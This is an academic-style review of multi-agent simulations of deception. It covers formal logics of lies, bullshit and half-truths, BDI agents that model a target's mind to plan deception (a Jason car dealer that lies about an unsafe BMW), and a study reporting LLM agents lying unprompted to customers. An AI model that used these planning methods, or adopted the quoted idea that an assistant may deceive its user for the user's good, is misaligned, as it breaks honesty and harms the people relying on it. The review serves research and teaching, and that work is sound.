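# Modelling deception in mixed societies of humans and machines with multi-agent systems

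## What is modelled when agents in a simulation deceive each other?

Multi-agent models of deception are computer simulations in which agents try to mislead one another while researchers record the effects on the deceivers, their targets and the wider group. In this literature, an agent is a person, a program or a simulated version of either that acts on its beliefs and desires. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that interact in a shared environment, real or simulated. The field emerged around 2000, when software began to trade and negotiate for its owners. It draws on philosophy, the psychology of communication and game theory.

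Many of these models are meant to represent a hybrid society. Hamann and colleagues (2016) use the term in *Hybrid Societies* for self-organising collectives with unlike members, such as robots among bees or fish, or people who interact with and through technical systems. They call these collectives "societies" because the members have their own agency and interact persistently. The members also influence each other. For example, robots have to learn which signals influence the bees, and the bees' responses affect what the whole system does next.

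In an online marketplace, for example, human sellers list goods, bidding programs compete with human bidders, ranking software determines who sees what, and text generators write some of the reviews. A seller can mislead a buyer, a bidding program can mislead a seller, and one program can mislead another. What we can learn about deception from simulating such a marketplace depends on what the programmer has coded as deception.

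### Two definitions

The broadest philosophical definition of deception is a list that Chisholm and Feehan drew up in 1977. According to *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* (Sarkadi, 2024), it describes four ways a deceiver can affect another person's beliefs: the person acquires a false belief, keeps one, loses a true belief, or fails to gain a true one. The deceiver may cause each of these or merely allow it, which makes eight ways to deceive. The list covers half-truths and omissions as well as lies.

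Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, objected that such a list sorts the instances without explaining what they have in common. Sarkadi, a computer scientist, agrees and adopts a functional definition. He defines deception as an intentional process in which the deceiver tries, by lying or by other means, to make a target believe something the deceiver believes to be false, in order to reach some further goal. Programmers can use this definition because they can build each of its parts into an agent, which needs a belief, an intended belief in someone else, and a goal.

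Under this definition, the deceiver's own belief determines what counts as false, so an agent that is mistaken about the world can attempt deception and end up telling the truth. In *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) call a deception successful only when the target adopts the exact belief the deceiver intended, which the deceiver itself thinks is false.

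Two simulations of "deception" may model different things. An agent that blocks a message to keep its target ignorant deceives according to Chisholm and Feehan, but not under Sarkadi's wording, because the target comes to believe nothing new. *Information-theoretic models of deception* (Kopp, Korb and Mills, 2018) falls between the two positions. It defines deception as an action, or a deliberate inaction, that aims to create or maintain a false belief. Yet some of the techniques it models, such as openly flooding a channel with noise or disabling the target's means of gathering information, leave the target merely uncertain and aware of the attack.

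### Deception that nobody intended

Researchers disagree about whether deception requires intention. Sorell and Draper, writing about robots, hold that it requires the intentional creation of false beliefs. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue that someone who thinks a social robot has feelings and cares about them is deceived even if nobody set out to produce that belief. The disagreement is partly about responsibility. If deception requires intention, one has to identify the person or machine that intended it, whereas if a false belief is enough, the harm can be discussed before blame is assigned.

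The media scholar Simone Natale coined the term "banal" deception for the unintended kind. Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023), in *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, summarise his idea as the claim that deception will happen when people interact with a technology in the right context, whether or not the technology intends to deceive. A voice assistant with a warm, human-sounding voice would be an example. Natale also describes deception as part of how digital platforms ordinarily work. Umbrello and Natale (2024), who contrast banal deception with "strong" deception, want designers to use it for social good while avoiding its risks.

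Banal deception does not meet the functional definition, because the machine need not believe the opposite of what it conveys. Sarkadi, Panisson and their co-authors use an even stricter definition, under which causing a false belief is not deception if the speaker had no model of the target's mind, since a random act could have had the same result. This rule is reasonable for studying deliberate deceivers, but it excludes much of what people would complain about. Ordinary usage seems to be broader. In an experiment reported in *Can a robot lie?* (Kneer, 2020), participants were as willing to call a robot's lie a lie as a human's, and blamed the robot as much. This is evidence of how people use the word "lie", but it does not settle whether the robot intended anything.

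### Other minds, and three theories of human deception

An agent that wants to give another agent a false belief needs some idea of what the other already believes. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for an agent's model of what another agent believes, wants and intends. In the notation of the 2019 model, B_i(B_j(ψ)) means that agent i believes that agent j believes the statement ψ.

Developmental psychologists have offered two accounts of how children understand other people's minds. According to "theory-theory", the child reasons from concepts and beliefs about how other people think. According to simulation theory, the child imagines being in the other person's situation and works out what it would think there. Sarkadi favours a hybrid for artificial agents, in which the agent stores what it takes the target to believe and desire, then reasons from those premises as the target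 would. On this account, deception is one use of theory of mind. This fits with how psychologists trace the capacity in children, which is by testing whether a child understands that others can hold false beliefs.

Modellers have taken the rest of the psychology from communication research. Researchers in an older tradition looked for cues to deception, such as fleeting facial expressions, but Sarkadi reports that there is now fairly strong agreement that cues let people detect deception only slightly better than chance. He builds on three other theories.

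Levine's truth-default theory holds that people ordinarily presume honesty until something in the context prompts suspicion. What a speaker says and what the listener already knows matter more than whether the speaker fidgets. Modellers borrow this default of trust. *The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) simulates a whole population and builds in the default by having only specialised agents, called interrogators, expose deceivers. Interrogators give up some of their own payoff to check others.

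Most of the numerical variables come from Buller and Burgoon's interpersonal deception theory, which concerns the constraints on both parties during an exchange. These variables are cognitive load, the effort that deceiving or detecting takes; leakage, the evidence against the message that a deceiver gives away; and communicative skill, the ability to deliver the message with little effort and little risk of exposure. Leakage rises with load and falls with skill. Simulations do not always use the variables as the theory defines them. In the 2019 model, communicative skill measures how well the deceiver can read the target's trust, whereas in the 2021 simulation it helps determine the burden of deceiving.

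Information Manipulation Theory 2, by McCornack and colleagues, describes how speakers produce deceptive speech. Modellers take two inferences from it. In *pars pro toto* ("the part for the whole"), the speaker selects the few pieces of information that will convey the intended meaning in context. In *totum ex parte* ("the whole from the part"), the listener reconstructs that meaning from the pieces. Suppose someone selling a car mentions that it passed inspection in March, but not that the gearbox failed in May. The buyer infers that the car is sound, although the seller has said nothing false.

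These theories disagree about cognitive load. McCornack and colleagues argue that lying and telling the truth involve the same load, while interpersonal deception theory treats load as the source of leakage. A modeller who penalises deceivers for extra effort therefore takes a side in an open dispute, and the choice can determine the result. In the simulations of Kopp and colleagues, whether deceivers could establish themselves in a population was highly sensitive to the size of the penalty for deceiving.

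### Two levels of model

Sarkadi separates models of an interaction from models of a whole system's state. An interaction-level model follows individual agents through a conversation and records what each believed and inferred, and why the deceiver chose one answer over another, so it can explain why a given deception worked. A population-level model leaves out the reasoning and tracks how many agents in a large group follow each strategy, which can show whether deceivers spread.

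Hamann and colleagues call the behaviour of individuals microscopic and that of the group macroscopic. They regard it as a basic unsolved problem both to predict a group's behaviour from that of its individuals and to find the individual rules that would produce a desired group behaviour. They add that evolutionary game theory often abstracts away the behavioural rules that generate the dynamics.

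The 2021 simulation simplifies deception drastically. Its deceiver takes a share of a common pot and contributes nothing, but looks like a contributor and so escapes the agents who punish open free-riders. The deceiver has no beliefs about anybody. It is a strategy with certain payoffs, and it satisfies the functional definition of deception only if one assumes that the strategy stands for agents who have the relevant beliefs and intentions. But because the calculations don't depend on intention, a model of this kind could represent banal deception as well as deliberate fraud, which a model built on theory of mind cannot do.

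### How an evolutionary simulation runs

Most population-level models use methods from the study of evolution, although their agents do not need to be born or die. Agents receive payoffs and copy strategies that earn high payoffs. The public goods game that Sarkadi and colleagues use illustrates this process.

The population has 100 agents, and in each round five of them play. Each player may contribute one unit to a pot. The program triples the pot and divides it equally among the five, including those who gave nothing. With r for the multiplier, c for the contribution, M for the number of players and M_C for the number who contribute, every player receives

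r × c × M_C / M.

If all five contribute 1 unit each, everyone receives 3, a net gain of 2. If one withholds, everyone receives 3 × 4/5 = 2.4, so the four contributors net 1.4 and the free-rider keeps the full 2.4. A contributor gets back only 0.6 of each unit put in, so without punishment an individual always earns more by withholding. Yet a group of contributors does better than a group of free-riders, who all earn nothing.

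Agents may then imitate others by switching to another strategy, with a probability that depends on how the payoffs compare. A parameter called imitation strength sets how strongly payoff differences affect this choice; at its limit, agents always adopt the strategy with the higher payoff. Imitation represents social learning in people, and in programs it can represent owners replacing their software after seeing a rival's do better.

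Agents also occasionally try a strategy at random, regardless of its payoff, at a rate of 0.001 in this study. Modellers call this mutation or exploration, and use it to represent both mistakes and deliberate experiments. Without it, a strategy that had died out could never return. The researchers repeat the cycle 100,000 times and track how common each strategy becomes.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once common, it cannot be displaced by a rare alternative. Contributing is not stable in the plain game, because a lone free-rider among contributors earns more than they do. Free-riding is stable against contributors, because a lone contributor among four free-riders contributes 1, gets back 0.6 and ends up worse off than everyone else. Which strategies are stable depends on the alternatives the programmer allows. In this study, agents may also sit out for a fixed payoff of 0.3, which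 is better than playing a game in which nobody contributes. Modellers add deceivers as one more alternative, then test whether they can invade and whether any other strategy can then displace them.

### Must artificial agents deceive?

Part of the case for building such models is Castelfranchi's prediction in *Artificial liars* (2000) that computers will "necessarily" deceive people and each other, out of goodwill as well as malice. The argument is that agents pursuing goals on someone's behalf will sometimes be in situations where a false belief in another party serves the goal better than a true one, so competent agents will sometimes create false beliefs.

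Castelfranchi's longer abstract, *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other*, gives several examples. A database protects confidential records by giving unauthorised users wrong answers and cover stories. A bidding agent hides the most its owner would pay. A personal assistant misleads its own user for the user's good, much as a doctor plays down side effects to avoid discouraging a patient. Other agents will deceive because they work for dishonest people.

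The database is the best of the examples, because refusing to answer can reveal that there is something to hide, and a cover story avoids that. However, an owner could still refuse and accept that risk.

The auction is a weaker example. In ordinary bargaining both sides expect a low opening offer, so it may not give anyone a false belief. The rules can also remove the motive to deceive. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding one's true value is the best policy. Castelfranchi himself asks how to design mechanisms that reduce the incentive to lie, and he cites Ephrati and Rosenschein's work on self-interested agents, which concerns the Clarke tax, a charge designed to make honest reporting in their interest. As for the assistant, he writes only that it "should probably" deceive its user, and then asks whether future agents will share the doctor's paternalism.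 Neither remark shows that deception is necessary.

Researchers disagree about whether a machine can itself be the deceiver. In *Lying, computers and self-awareness*, Castro (2021) argues that a computer, insofar as it is a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of computation), cannot lie because it cannot represent to itself that it is lying. Sarkadi and colleagues hold that AI can deceive deliberately, and point to existing programs that plan deception by reasoning about a target's beliefs. If Castro were right, the database would still issue its cover story, but the intention to deceive would belong to whoever built or commissioned it.

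Machine learning makes the prediction more plausible than it was in 2000, because agents can now learn to deceive without their designers intending it. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, by Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, is motivated by the worry that agents might learn deceptive strategies in pursuit of their objectives, and defines what it is for an agent to have an incentive to deceive. According to a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, it is unsurprising when systems trained on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, learn deceit, because their makers optimised them for settings in which it can be an advantage. An incentive doesn't make deception inevitable, since the agent must also be able to deceive, the disadvantages must be small enough, and there must be no honest method that works as well.

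Deception is therefore necessary only in the sense that, among many agents with many owners and goals, some will almost certainly create false beliefs on purpose, whether for their own ends or someone else's. We can't infer from this whether any particular agent will deceive, or how common deception will be. Both depend on what agents gain by deceiving, what they lose by it, and the rules they operate under, which a simulation can vary one at a time.

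The results of deception depend partly on how readily the targets believe what they hear. In *The Role of Trust and Deception in Virtual Societies*, Castelfranchi and Tan (2002) called for a theory of trust and deception together, because artificial agents dealing with people have to reason about whether a person is trustworthy and whether that person is deceiving them. The two are hard to separate in a model because a deceiver achieves little against a target that believes nothing, and an agent that never meets deception has no use for caution. The organisers of *Deception, Fraud and Trust in Agent Societies*, a workshop at Autonomous Agents 2001, complained that most research on agents assumed full trust.

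The joint theory was slow to develop. In *Trust in Virtual Societies*, a review of a volume edited by Castelfranchi and Tan, Coelho praised the volume's clear account of trust but could not find what the contributors had agreed on. Two decades later, AI research still focused far more on trust than on deception. Sarkadi counted 10,493 AI publications from 2000 to the start of 2022 with "trust" in the title or abstract, and 1,480 with "deception".

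## How is a lie distinguished from other deception in agent communication?

In the earlier example, a car seller misleads a buyer with a true statement. She knows the car's brakes are worn but says it passed last year's inspection, so the buyer infers that the brakes are sound. Whether she has lied depends on what she believed and what she wanted the buyer to believe, so a programmer needs a notation for both to represent this case. Researchers first developed such a notation for honest agents.

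### Messages as actions

Programs exchange information in an agent communication language, a shared vocabulary of messages. According to *Agent Communication Languages*, an introduction to the subject, Genesereth defined a software agent in 1992 as any system that uses such a language. Two examples are KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and the language of a standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA). In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) trace both to speech act theory, which treats speaking as a way of acting, such as asserting, requesting or promising something. A message therefore has a type, such as "inform" or "request", as well as content. Milkowski and Weninger classify the dialogue of language models in a similar way.

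FIPA (2002), in its *Communicative Act Library Specification*, defines each type by its preconditions and its "rational effect", the result for which an agent would choose it. When agent i informs agent j that φ is true, these are:

Precondition: B_i(φ) ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j(φ) ∨ Uif_j(φ))

Rational effect: B_j(φ)

B_i(φ) means that i believes φ, and the symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". Bif_j(φ) means that j believes either φ or its negation. Uif_j(φ) means that j leans towards one of them without being sure. So the seller can inform the buyer that the brakes are sound only if she believes it and does not think he already believes or leans towards either answer. If she thinks he is unsure, the right message is "confirm".

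The sender must also intend the effect. FIPA defines an intention as a goal that leads the agent to act, and that the agent keeps until it believes the goal has been reached or is out of reach. FIPA describes its logic as similar in many respects to one that Cohen and Levesque published in 1990. The buyer who receives an "inform" message may conclude that the seller believes its content and wants him to believe it too. Whether he believes it depends, according to FIPA, on his trust in her sincerity and reliability.

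### The sincerity condition

A liar breaks the condition B_i(φ). If the seller says "The brakes are sound" while believing they are worn, she may still meet every other requirement by wanting the buyer to believe her and thinking he has no view yet. But by the definition she has not informed him of anything, even though her program sent a message labelled "inform".

The buyer is just as restricted. FIPA's informal description leaves room for distrust, but one of its formal rules requires every agent to believe that whoever performed an act met the act's lasting preconditions. A buyer who follows that rule cannot recognise an "inform" message as a lie. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) quotes an earlier critic who made this objection to Arcol, a language whose agents must be sincere and may assume that others are. The critic concluded that nobody could use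 Arcol for electronic commerce or any kind of negotiation. The objection also applies to FIPA's language, which is related to Arcol. *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals* put Arcol forward for standardisation.

The condition is also hard to enforce because it concerns a private state of mind. FIPA admitted that it had not solved how to test whether an agent conforms to the definitions. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) describes how this led other researchers to define messages by the public commitments they create. Under that approach, the seller is answerable for her claim about the brakes whatever she believed. Others can check the claim against the car, but the commitment alone does not show whether she lied or made an honest mistake.

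Even perfect enforcement would not prevent deception in the market. The seller's original statement is a correct "inform" message because she believes the car passed, thinks the buyer does not know this, and wants him to believe it. But she also wants him to form a false belief about the brakes, which the message does not mention.

### Four kinds of dishonesty

Sakama and his co-authors add two operators to belief. C_ij(σ) means that i communicates σ to j, and I_i(σ) means that i intends σ to be the case. They call the seller's statement a half-truth. With "passed" for the inspection result and "sound" for the state of the brakes, its definition is:

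C_ij(passed) ∧ B_i(passed) ∧ I_i(B_j(passed)) ∧ ¬B_i(B_j(sound)) ∧ B_i(B_j(passed → sound)) ∧ B_i(¬sound) ∧ ¬C_ij(¬sound) ∧ I_i(B_j(sound))

The first three conditions describe sincere communication: she tells him that the car passed inspection, believes it, and wants him to believe it. She does not think he already believes the brakes are sound, but she expects him to infer this from the inspection. She believes the brakes are not sound, does not tell him so, and intends him to reach the false conclusion.

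Small changes to what she says or believes produce the other three kinds.

| What the seller does | Definition | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the brakes are worn and says they are sound | C_ij(sound) ∧ B_i(¬sound) ∧ I_i(B_j(sound)) | Lie |
| Has no idea about the brakes and says they are sound | C_ij(sound) ∧ ¬B_i(sound) ∧ ¬B_i(¬sound) | Bullshit |
| Believes the brakes are worn and keeps quiet, so that the buyer will not find out | ¬C_ij(¬sound) ∧ B_i(¬sound) ∧ I_i(¬B_j(¬sound)) | Withholding information |

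As in the functional definition of deception, whether the seller is lying depends on what she believes. If she believes the brakes are faulty, but a mechanic has replaced them without telling her, her statement that they are sound is true and still a lie. Caminada's *Truth, Lies and Bullshit* uses a simpler definition, in which a liar says something while knowing that it is false. This definition excludes the seller, because she cannot know that her statement is false when it is true.

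Sakama and colleagues prove that whenever someone communicates a sentence and intends the hearer to believe it, the act is exactly one of sincere communication, a lie or bullshit. Half-truths count as sincere communication. Withholding information overlaps with the other categories, because anyone who lies that the brakes are sound, or implies it with a half-truth, also withholds the fact that they are not. A longer statement is a lie if any part of it is a lie, so "It passed last year's inspection and the brakes are sound" is a lie as a whole.

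Some lies need a different definition. In an example from the philosopher James Mahon, a crime boss tells a man he has discovered to be an undercover agent that there are no informants in the gang. The agent knows this is false, so the boss can only intend him to think that the boss believes it, and the intention becomes I_i(B_j(B_i(σ))). Philosophers have proposed many such variants, and Sakama (2011), in *Logical Definitions of Lying*, formalised twelve of them in modal logic to compare them.

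The formal definition of bullshit requires only that the speaker has no belief either way, whereas Harry Frankfurt, the philosopher who introduced the category, was describing indifference to the truth. A seller who doesn't know whether the brakes are sound, but anxiously hopes they are and says so, meets the formal definition as well as one who does not care. Caminada uses the example of a financial adviser to show that motive matters in practice. If the adviser earns a commission on certain products, he has a reason to make clients believe particular falsehoods. If clients pay him by the hour, he has no reason to favour one product, but he still has to appear knowledgeable, which gives him a reason to bullshit.

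Caminada also explains that half-truths work because people draw conclusions that further information would overturn, which logicians call non-monotonic reasoning. In his example, someone who wants a friend to visit mentions that the newspaper predicts good weather but leaves out that the more reliable television forecast predicts rain. In this kind of reasoning, a missing fact can lead a person to a wrong conclusion, whereas in classical logic it can only make him miss conclusions.

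The definition of a half-truth above uses the classical "if ... then", which conflicts with how its inventors describe half-truths. They write that a half-truth combined with a further sincere statement need not be a half-truth, because the hearer may no longer draw the false conclusion. This is true of people. For example, a buyer who hears that a car passed last year's inspection but has since towed a caravan across the Alps may well want the brakes checked. In classical logic, however, whatever follows from "passed" also follows from "passed" together with any other fact. The combination therefore still meets the definition if the seller wants the buyer to believe both facts.

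In their terminology, none of the four acts is deception unless it succeeds, meaning that what the seller did causes the buyer to believe the brakes are sound. O'Neill's older definition left out this causal link, so a seller who wanted the buyer to hold the false belief would have deceived him even if he had got it from a friend. Adding the link fixes this, but their sketch of deception by bullshit requires only that the buyer believes the statement. If the unchecked brakes turn out to be fine, he has been "deceived" into a true belief. Under the functional definition that Sarkadi adopts, bullshit is not deception, since the seller does not believe the opposite of what she says.

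### What a lie does to the hearer

The definitions so far classify an act but don't describe how it changes anyone's beliefs. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) treats a lie as an operation on a model of what each agent believes. The model contains a set of possible situations, and an agent believes whatever is true in all the situations it considers possible. An announcement changes which situations the hearer considers possible.

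Van Ditmarsch's only precondition for a lie is that the speaker believes the statement to be false. If she believes it to be true, the announcement is truthful, and if she has no belief either way, she is bluffing. He leaves out intention, so an obvious joke also meets the precondition for a lie. *On the Logic of Lying* simplifies further by making the speaker an outside observer whose beliefs the listeners take as the truth, so a lie is just a false announcement and the speaker can never be honestly mistaken.

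Suppose the seller lies that the brakes are sound. If the buyer has no view, he ends up believing her, whichever of three kinds of hearer he is. The kinds differ only when he already believes that the brakes are worn, perhaps because he has seen a garage bill:

- A credulous buyer accepts the statement anyway. No situation fits both of his beliefs, so he is left with none that he considers possible, and his beliefs are inconsistent.
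- A sceptical buyer accepts only what is consistent with his beliefs. He rejects the statement and goes on believing that the brakes are worn.
- A belief-revising buyer gives up his old belief and consistently adopts the new one.

In each case the seller still believes that the brakes are worn.

Agents can also lie about what they know, and telling such a lie can change whether the statement is true. Van Ditmarsch illustrates this with a riddle. Anne has the number 2 and Bill has 3. Each knows only their own number and that the two numbers differ by one. Anne truthfully says that she does not know Bill's number, which rules out that she has 0. Bill then lies that he knows hers, when he cannot tell whether she has 2 or 4. Anne believes him and concludes that he has 1, since with 1 he would now know that she has 2. She mistakenly announces that she knows his number. She would have had no reason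 to say this if she had 4, so Bill learns that she has 2, and his earlier claim becomes true.

### What the logics leave out

These logics separate cases that people often conflate in everyday language, and a programmer can use them to build agents that choose among lies, bullshit and half-truths. But the logics don't represent degrees of trust. In van Ditmarsch's work, hearers accept or reject a lie by fixed rules, and he contrasts this with the approach of economists, who assign probabilities to lying.

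A hearer's degree of trust can greatly affect whether a lie succeeds. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models dealt with a simulated customer. The 11 models that lied fairly often without instructions to do so lied in about 38% of the relevant rounds, whatever the customer's initial trust. The share of lies that succeeded rose from about 18% at low trust to 58% at high trust. The customer was a program, so the figures are not estimates for people, but a logic with fixed types of hearer could not represent this difference in success.

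These logics also leave out effort, because their agents automatically believe everything that follows from their beliefs. The half-truth about the inspection takes more planning than a plain lie about the brakes, since the seller has to predict an inference. Sakama and colleagues cite a neuroscience experiment in which people needed more cognitive control when they told the truth in order to deceive, but in their system the half-truth is no harder than the lie.

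The seller also can't be caught. They mention that risk only when explaining why dishonest agents should tell the smallest lie that works, since a bigger one is easier to detect. They also advise agents to prefer bullshit to lying, withholding to bullshit, and half-truths to all three. If agents followed this ranking, a hearer who caught one telling a half-truth could perhaps still trust it not to lie. But the ranking reflects how the speaker behaves, not what happens to the hearer. The car seller followed it, and the buyer still has bad brakes.

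Other logics supply some of what is missing. In Baltag and Smets's logic, a hearer can rank "she is telling the truth" as more plausible than "she is lying", but not say by how much. Liau divides trust into the belief that a speaker is honest and the belief that she is right about the subject. A buyer could then trust the seller's honesty but doubt her knowledge of brakes. Doubting either one would not protect him from the half-truth, since she is both honest and right about the inspection. Not all newer logics add degrees of trust. *Computational trust as intuitionistic knowledge* (2026) proposes a single trust operator, chosen partly for its simplicity, while *Support + Belief = Decision Trust* (2024) cites a quantitative framework from 2022 that derives trust from belief.

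*Modal Logic Neural Networks* (2025) combines degrees of trust with a way to detect deceivers. Six language-model agents, one of them a saboteur, negotiated a budget of $50,000 over twelve rounds. The system learned a score for how much each agent should trust each of the others, lowered the scores for agents that contradicted themselves, and named the least trusted agent as the saboteur. The component that spots contradictions between sentences did about as well without the logic, which added a record of the statements that had lowered trust in an agent. A system of this kind would probably miss the car seller, because her statements don't contradict each other.

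## How does an artificial agent plan to deceive a particular target?

The logics of lying can classify the car seller's half-truth once she has told it, but they give no procedure for finding it. To plan a deception, a program has to represent what its target believes, test possible messages on that representation, and decide whether any of them is worth the risk. The most detailed programs of this kind use the BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) architecture.

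### Beliefs, goals and plans

A BDI agent stores its beliefs, goals and intentions separately. The belief base contains the facts and rules that the agent treats as true, and the goals describe states it is trying to bring about. The programmer also writes a library of plans, each with a trigger (such as an incoming question), a condition that must follow from the agent's beliefs, and a list of steps. When the agent adopts a plan, the plan becomes an intention and remains one until the agent finishes or drops it.

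The agent repeats a fixed cycle. It takes in observations and messages, updates its belief base and selects one event to deal with. It then finds the plans with a matching trigger, discards those whose conditions its beliefs don't support, and adopts one of the rest. Finally, it carries out a step of one of its intentions. *VEsNA-Pro* (Gatti, Casale and colleagues, 2026) extends this design by giving BDI agents temperaments and emotional states that influence which plan they choose, so that characters in video games behave less alike.

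A software car dealer might have two plans for answering the question "Is this car safe?" The first has a single step, sending a false answer, and applies when the buyer would believe that answer and buy the car because of it. Otherwise, the dealer uses the second plan and tells the truth. The deceptive plan is an ordinary plan except that its condition refers to the buyer's mind, so the dealer's belief base must contain a model of that mind.

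Sarkadi and colleagues show how to store such a model in Jason, a programming language for BDI agents that extends Rao's AgentSpeak language of 1996. The dealer's belief base includes entries of the following kinds:

| Entry | What the dealer believes |
|---|---|
| believes(buyer, p) | The buyer believes p |
| believes(buyer, ¬p) | The buyer believes that p is false |
| ¬believes(buyer, p) | The buyer does not believe p |
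| believes(buyer, inference(q, p)) | The buyer can infer q from p |

The model contains the buyer's beliefs and rules of inference, so the dealer can use it to simulate the buyer's reasoning. If the buyer believes p and can infer q from p, the dealer concludes that the buyer believes q. The dealer can also start with a belief it wants the buyer to have and work backwards to find the missing information that would lead him to infer it.

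The dealer must distinguish a buyer who has no view on p from one whose view it doesn't know. If its entries show that the buyer believes neither p nor ¬p, it can infer that he has no view on p. If it has no entries on his view of p, he may have no view, or he may have read the garage's report that morning. A dealer that confused the two cases might lie to someone who already knew the truth.

Jason labels each belief with its source, as in safe(car1)[source(seller)], and the dealer uses these labels to fill in its model of the buyer. The dealer assumes that the buyer believes whatever he has told it. This rule relies on the buyer being sincere, so a buyer who lied about what he knew could make the dealer plan its deception around beliefs he doesn't have.

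### Earlier deceivers

Researchers had built artificial deceivers before this. In 1987, Lambert modelled deception in the game of battleships and specified how a programmer should improve the computer's deceptive strategies after a human beat it. In *Deceiving in GOLEM*, Castelfranchi, Falcone and de Rosis (1998) studied agents that deceive in order to get help.

GOLEM uses the blocks world, a standard test environment for planning programs in which agents stack blocks. *The Great Deceivers* (Dias, Aylett and colleagues, 2013) describes GOLEM's agents as having conflicting goals because they want to build different structures from the same blocks. An agent can move blocks itself or ask another agent to do it. Agents differ in their abilities and in how readily they delegate tasks or take them on for others. They may misrepresent their abilities, goals or personalities. For example, an agent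 that can lift a block might pretend that it can't if it expects the other agent to help only those in need.

Falcone and Sadighi Firozabadi (1999), in *The challenge of trust*, list the kinds of deception that GOLEM allows. Each agent sees only part of the world, so others can mislead it about the rest. An agent can lie in a message, bluff through its behaviour, or say nothing while another agent goes on believing something false. It can also deceive by accident, because it does not know all the effects of its actions. To deceive on purpose, it needs a model of the other agent's mind, including that agent's abilities, goals, plans and personality.

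At the workshop where Castelfranchi and his co-authors presented this work, Sadighi Firozabadi and Jones proposed a formula for what the deceiver must believe about its target. As Falcone and Sadighi Firozabadi report it, agent a acts deceitfully towards agent b when

¬B_a(p) ∧ E_a(B_b(E_a(m))) ∧ B_a(E_a(m) ⇒_b p)

E_a(m) means that agent a brings about m, here by sending a message. The formula requires that a does not believe p, that a makes target b believe that a has sent m, and that a believes b will treat this as sufficient evidence for p. The arrow ⇒_b represents b's trust in the message. If a is wrong about that trust, the attempt fails. The formula covers bullshit as well as lies because a does not have to believe that p is false.

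GOLEM's agents cannot lie about the requests they have made to others or plan to make. Dias and colleagues attribute this to a lack of second-order reasoning, which is reasoning about what other agents think about other minds. Their own agents can reason this way because each one models another agent as a simplified copy of itself, with its own beliefs, inference rules and models of others. The number of models grows quickly with each level of reasoning. In a group of three, an agent that reasons to two levels needs six models: one of each companion, and two more inside each of those. Three levels require fourteen models, and four require thirty.

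When something happens, the program works out who perceived it and who could see whom. If A knows that B and C both saw an event but that B could not see C, A updates its models of B and C, but not its model of what B thinks C believes. Dias and colleagues used these agents to play Werewolf, a party game in which one player is secretly the werewolf and the others try to identify the werewolf through rounds of accusations. The werewolf accuses players it knows to be innocent. A goal or rule can carry the condition A:B:Suspects(A), which holds when the agent thinks that A thinks that B suspects A. An agent's models of others are still incomplete, because it assumes that everyone else uses its own inference rules and it cannot simulate how they plan.

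### Changing a belief indirectly

All of these models treat a belief as something that an agent either has or lacks. In *Can Computers Deliberately Deceive?*, De Rosis, Carofiglio and colleagues (2003) instead represent mental states with probabilities. Their simulator, "Mouth of Truth", uses belief networks, in which each node is a belief and the links record how probable one belief makes another. They apply it to Turing's imitation game, in which a hidden player tries to make a questioner misidentify it.

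Dias and colleagues illustrate how a deceiver can use these links. A sender who wants a receiver to doubt that it rained can claim that the floor outside is dry. The effect is easy to calculate with some invented numbers. Suppose the receiver thinks there is a 50% chance that it rained, and that a dry floor has a probability of 0.1 if it did and 0.9 if it didn't. If he accepts the claim about the floor, his probability for rain becomes

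(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1.

The sender has not mentioned rain. This could help if the receiver would be suspicious of a direct denial, for example because he knows the sender promised to bring in the washing. A sender with such a network can calculate the effect of each possible claim beforehand and compare the results.

The plan's success depends on how accurately the sender models the receiver. According to Dias and colleagues, the sender acts as if the receiver shared its beliefs and rules. In this example, the lie would be useless if the receiver knew that the floor was under a roof and the sender did not, because the receiver could then infer nothing about rain from a dry floor.

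### A dealer, a buyer and an unsafe car

*Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages* (Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues, 2018) describes the first deceptive agent that Sarkadi's group programmed in Jason. The agent could lie, bullshit and deceive, but it assumed complete certainty and did not simulate its target's reasoning to find the best deceptive action. The 2019 model by Sarkadi and colleagues adds this simulation and three sources of uncertainty, and applies them to the sale of a BMW that the dealer believes is unsafe.

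The dealer and the buyer both accept the rule that a safe car is worth buying, and the dealer's model of the buyer includes this rule. The buyer doesn't know whether the BMW is safe (ψ) but thinks the dealer knows, so he asks. The dealer believes that the car is unsafe and not worth buying, but it wants the buyer to believe "I should buy the BMW" (φ), so it looks for an answer that would lead him to believe φ.

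It begins by supposing that it answers "not safe". The simulated buyer believes this, and nothing in his beliefs then leads to φ. The dealer next supposes that it answers "safe". The simulated buyer believes ψ, applies his rule and concludes φ. In general, a message ψ passes the test if

M ∪ {ψ} ⊨ φ,

where M is the dealer's model of the buyer, ∪ adds the message to it, and ⊨ means that the conclusion follows logically.

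The simulation assumes that the buyer believes what he hears, so the dealer must also estimate whether he will. It uses three numbers between 0 and 1. The buyer's trust in the dealer's information is α, the dealer's communicative skill in reading that trust is β, and the dealer's confidence in its model of the buyer is γ. Its estimate of success is

θ = α × β × γ.

In the BMW sale, all three equal 0.8, so θ = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, which Sarkadi and colleagues round to 0.51.

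The dealer compares the estimate with a threshold that depends on its profile. A reckless dealer attempts deception when θ is at least 0.25, while a cautious one requires at least 0.75. Similarly, a credulous buyer believes the answer if α is at least 0.25, and a sceptical one only if α is at least 0.75. In this sale the dealer is reckless, so it says that the car is safe. The buyer is sceptical, but his trust of 0.8 is above his threshold, so he concludes that he should buy the car.

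A cautious dealer with the same numbers would have told the buyer the car was unsafe. When the estimate is too low, the dealer in the Jason version says what it believes or admits that it doesn't know.

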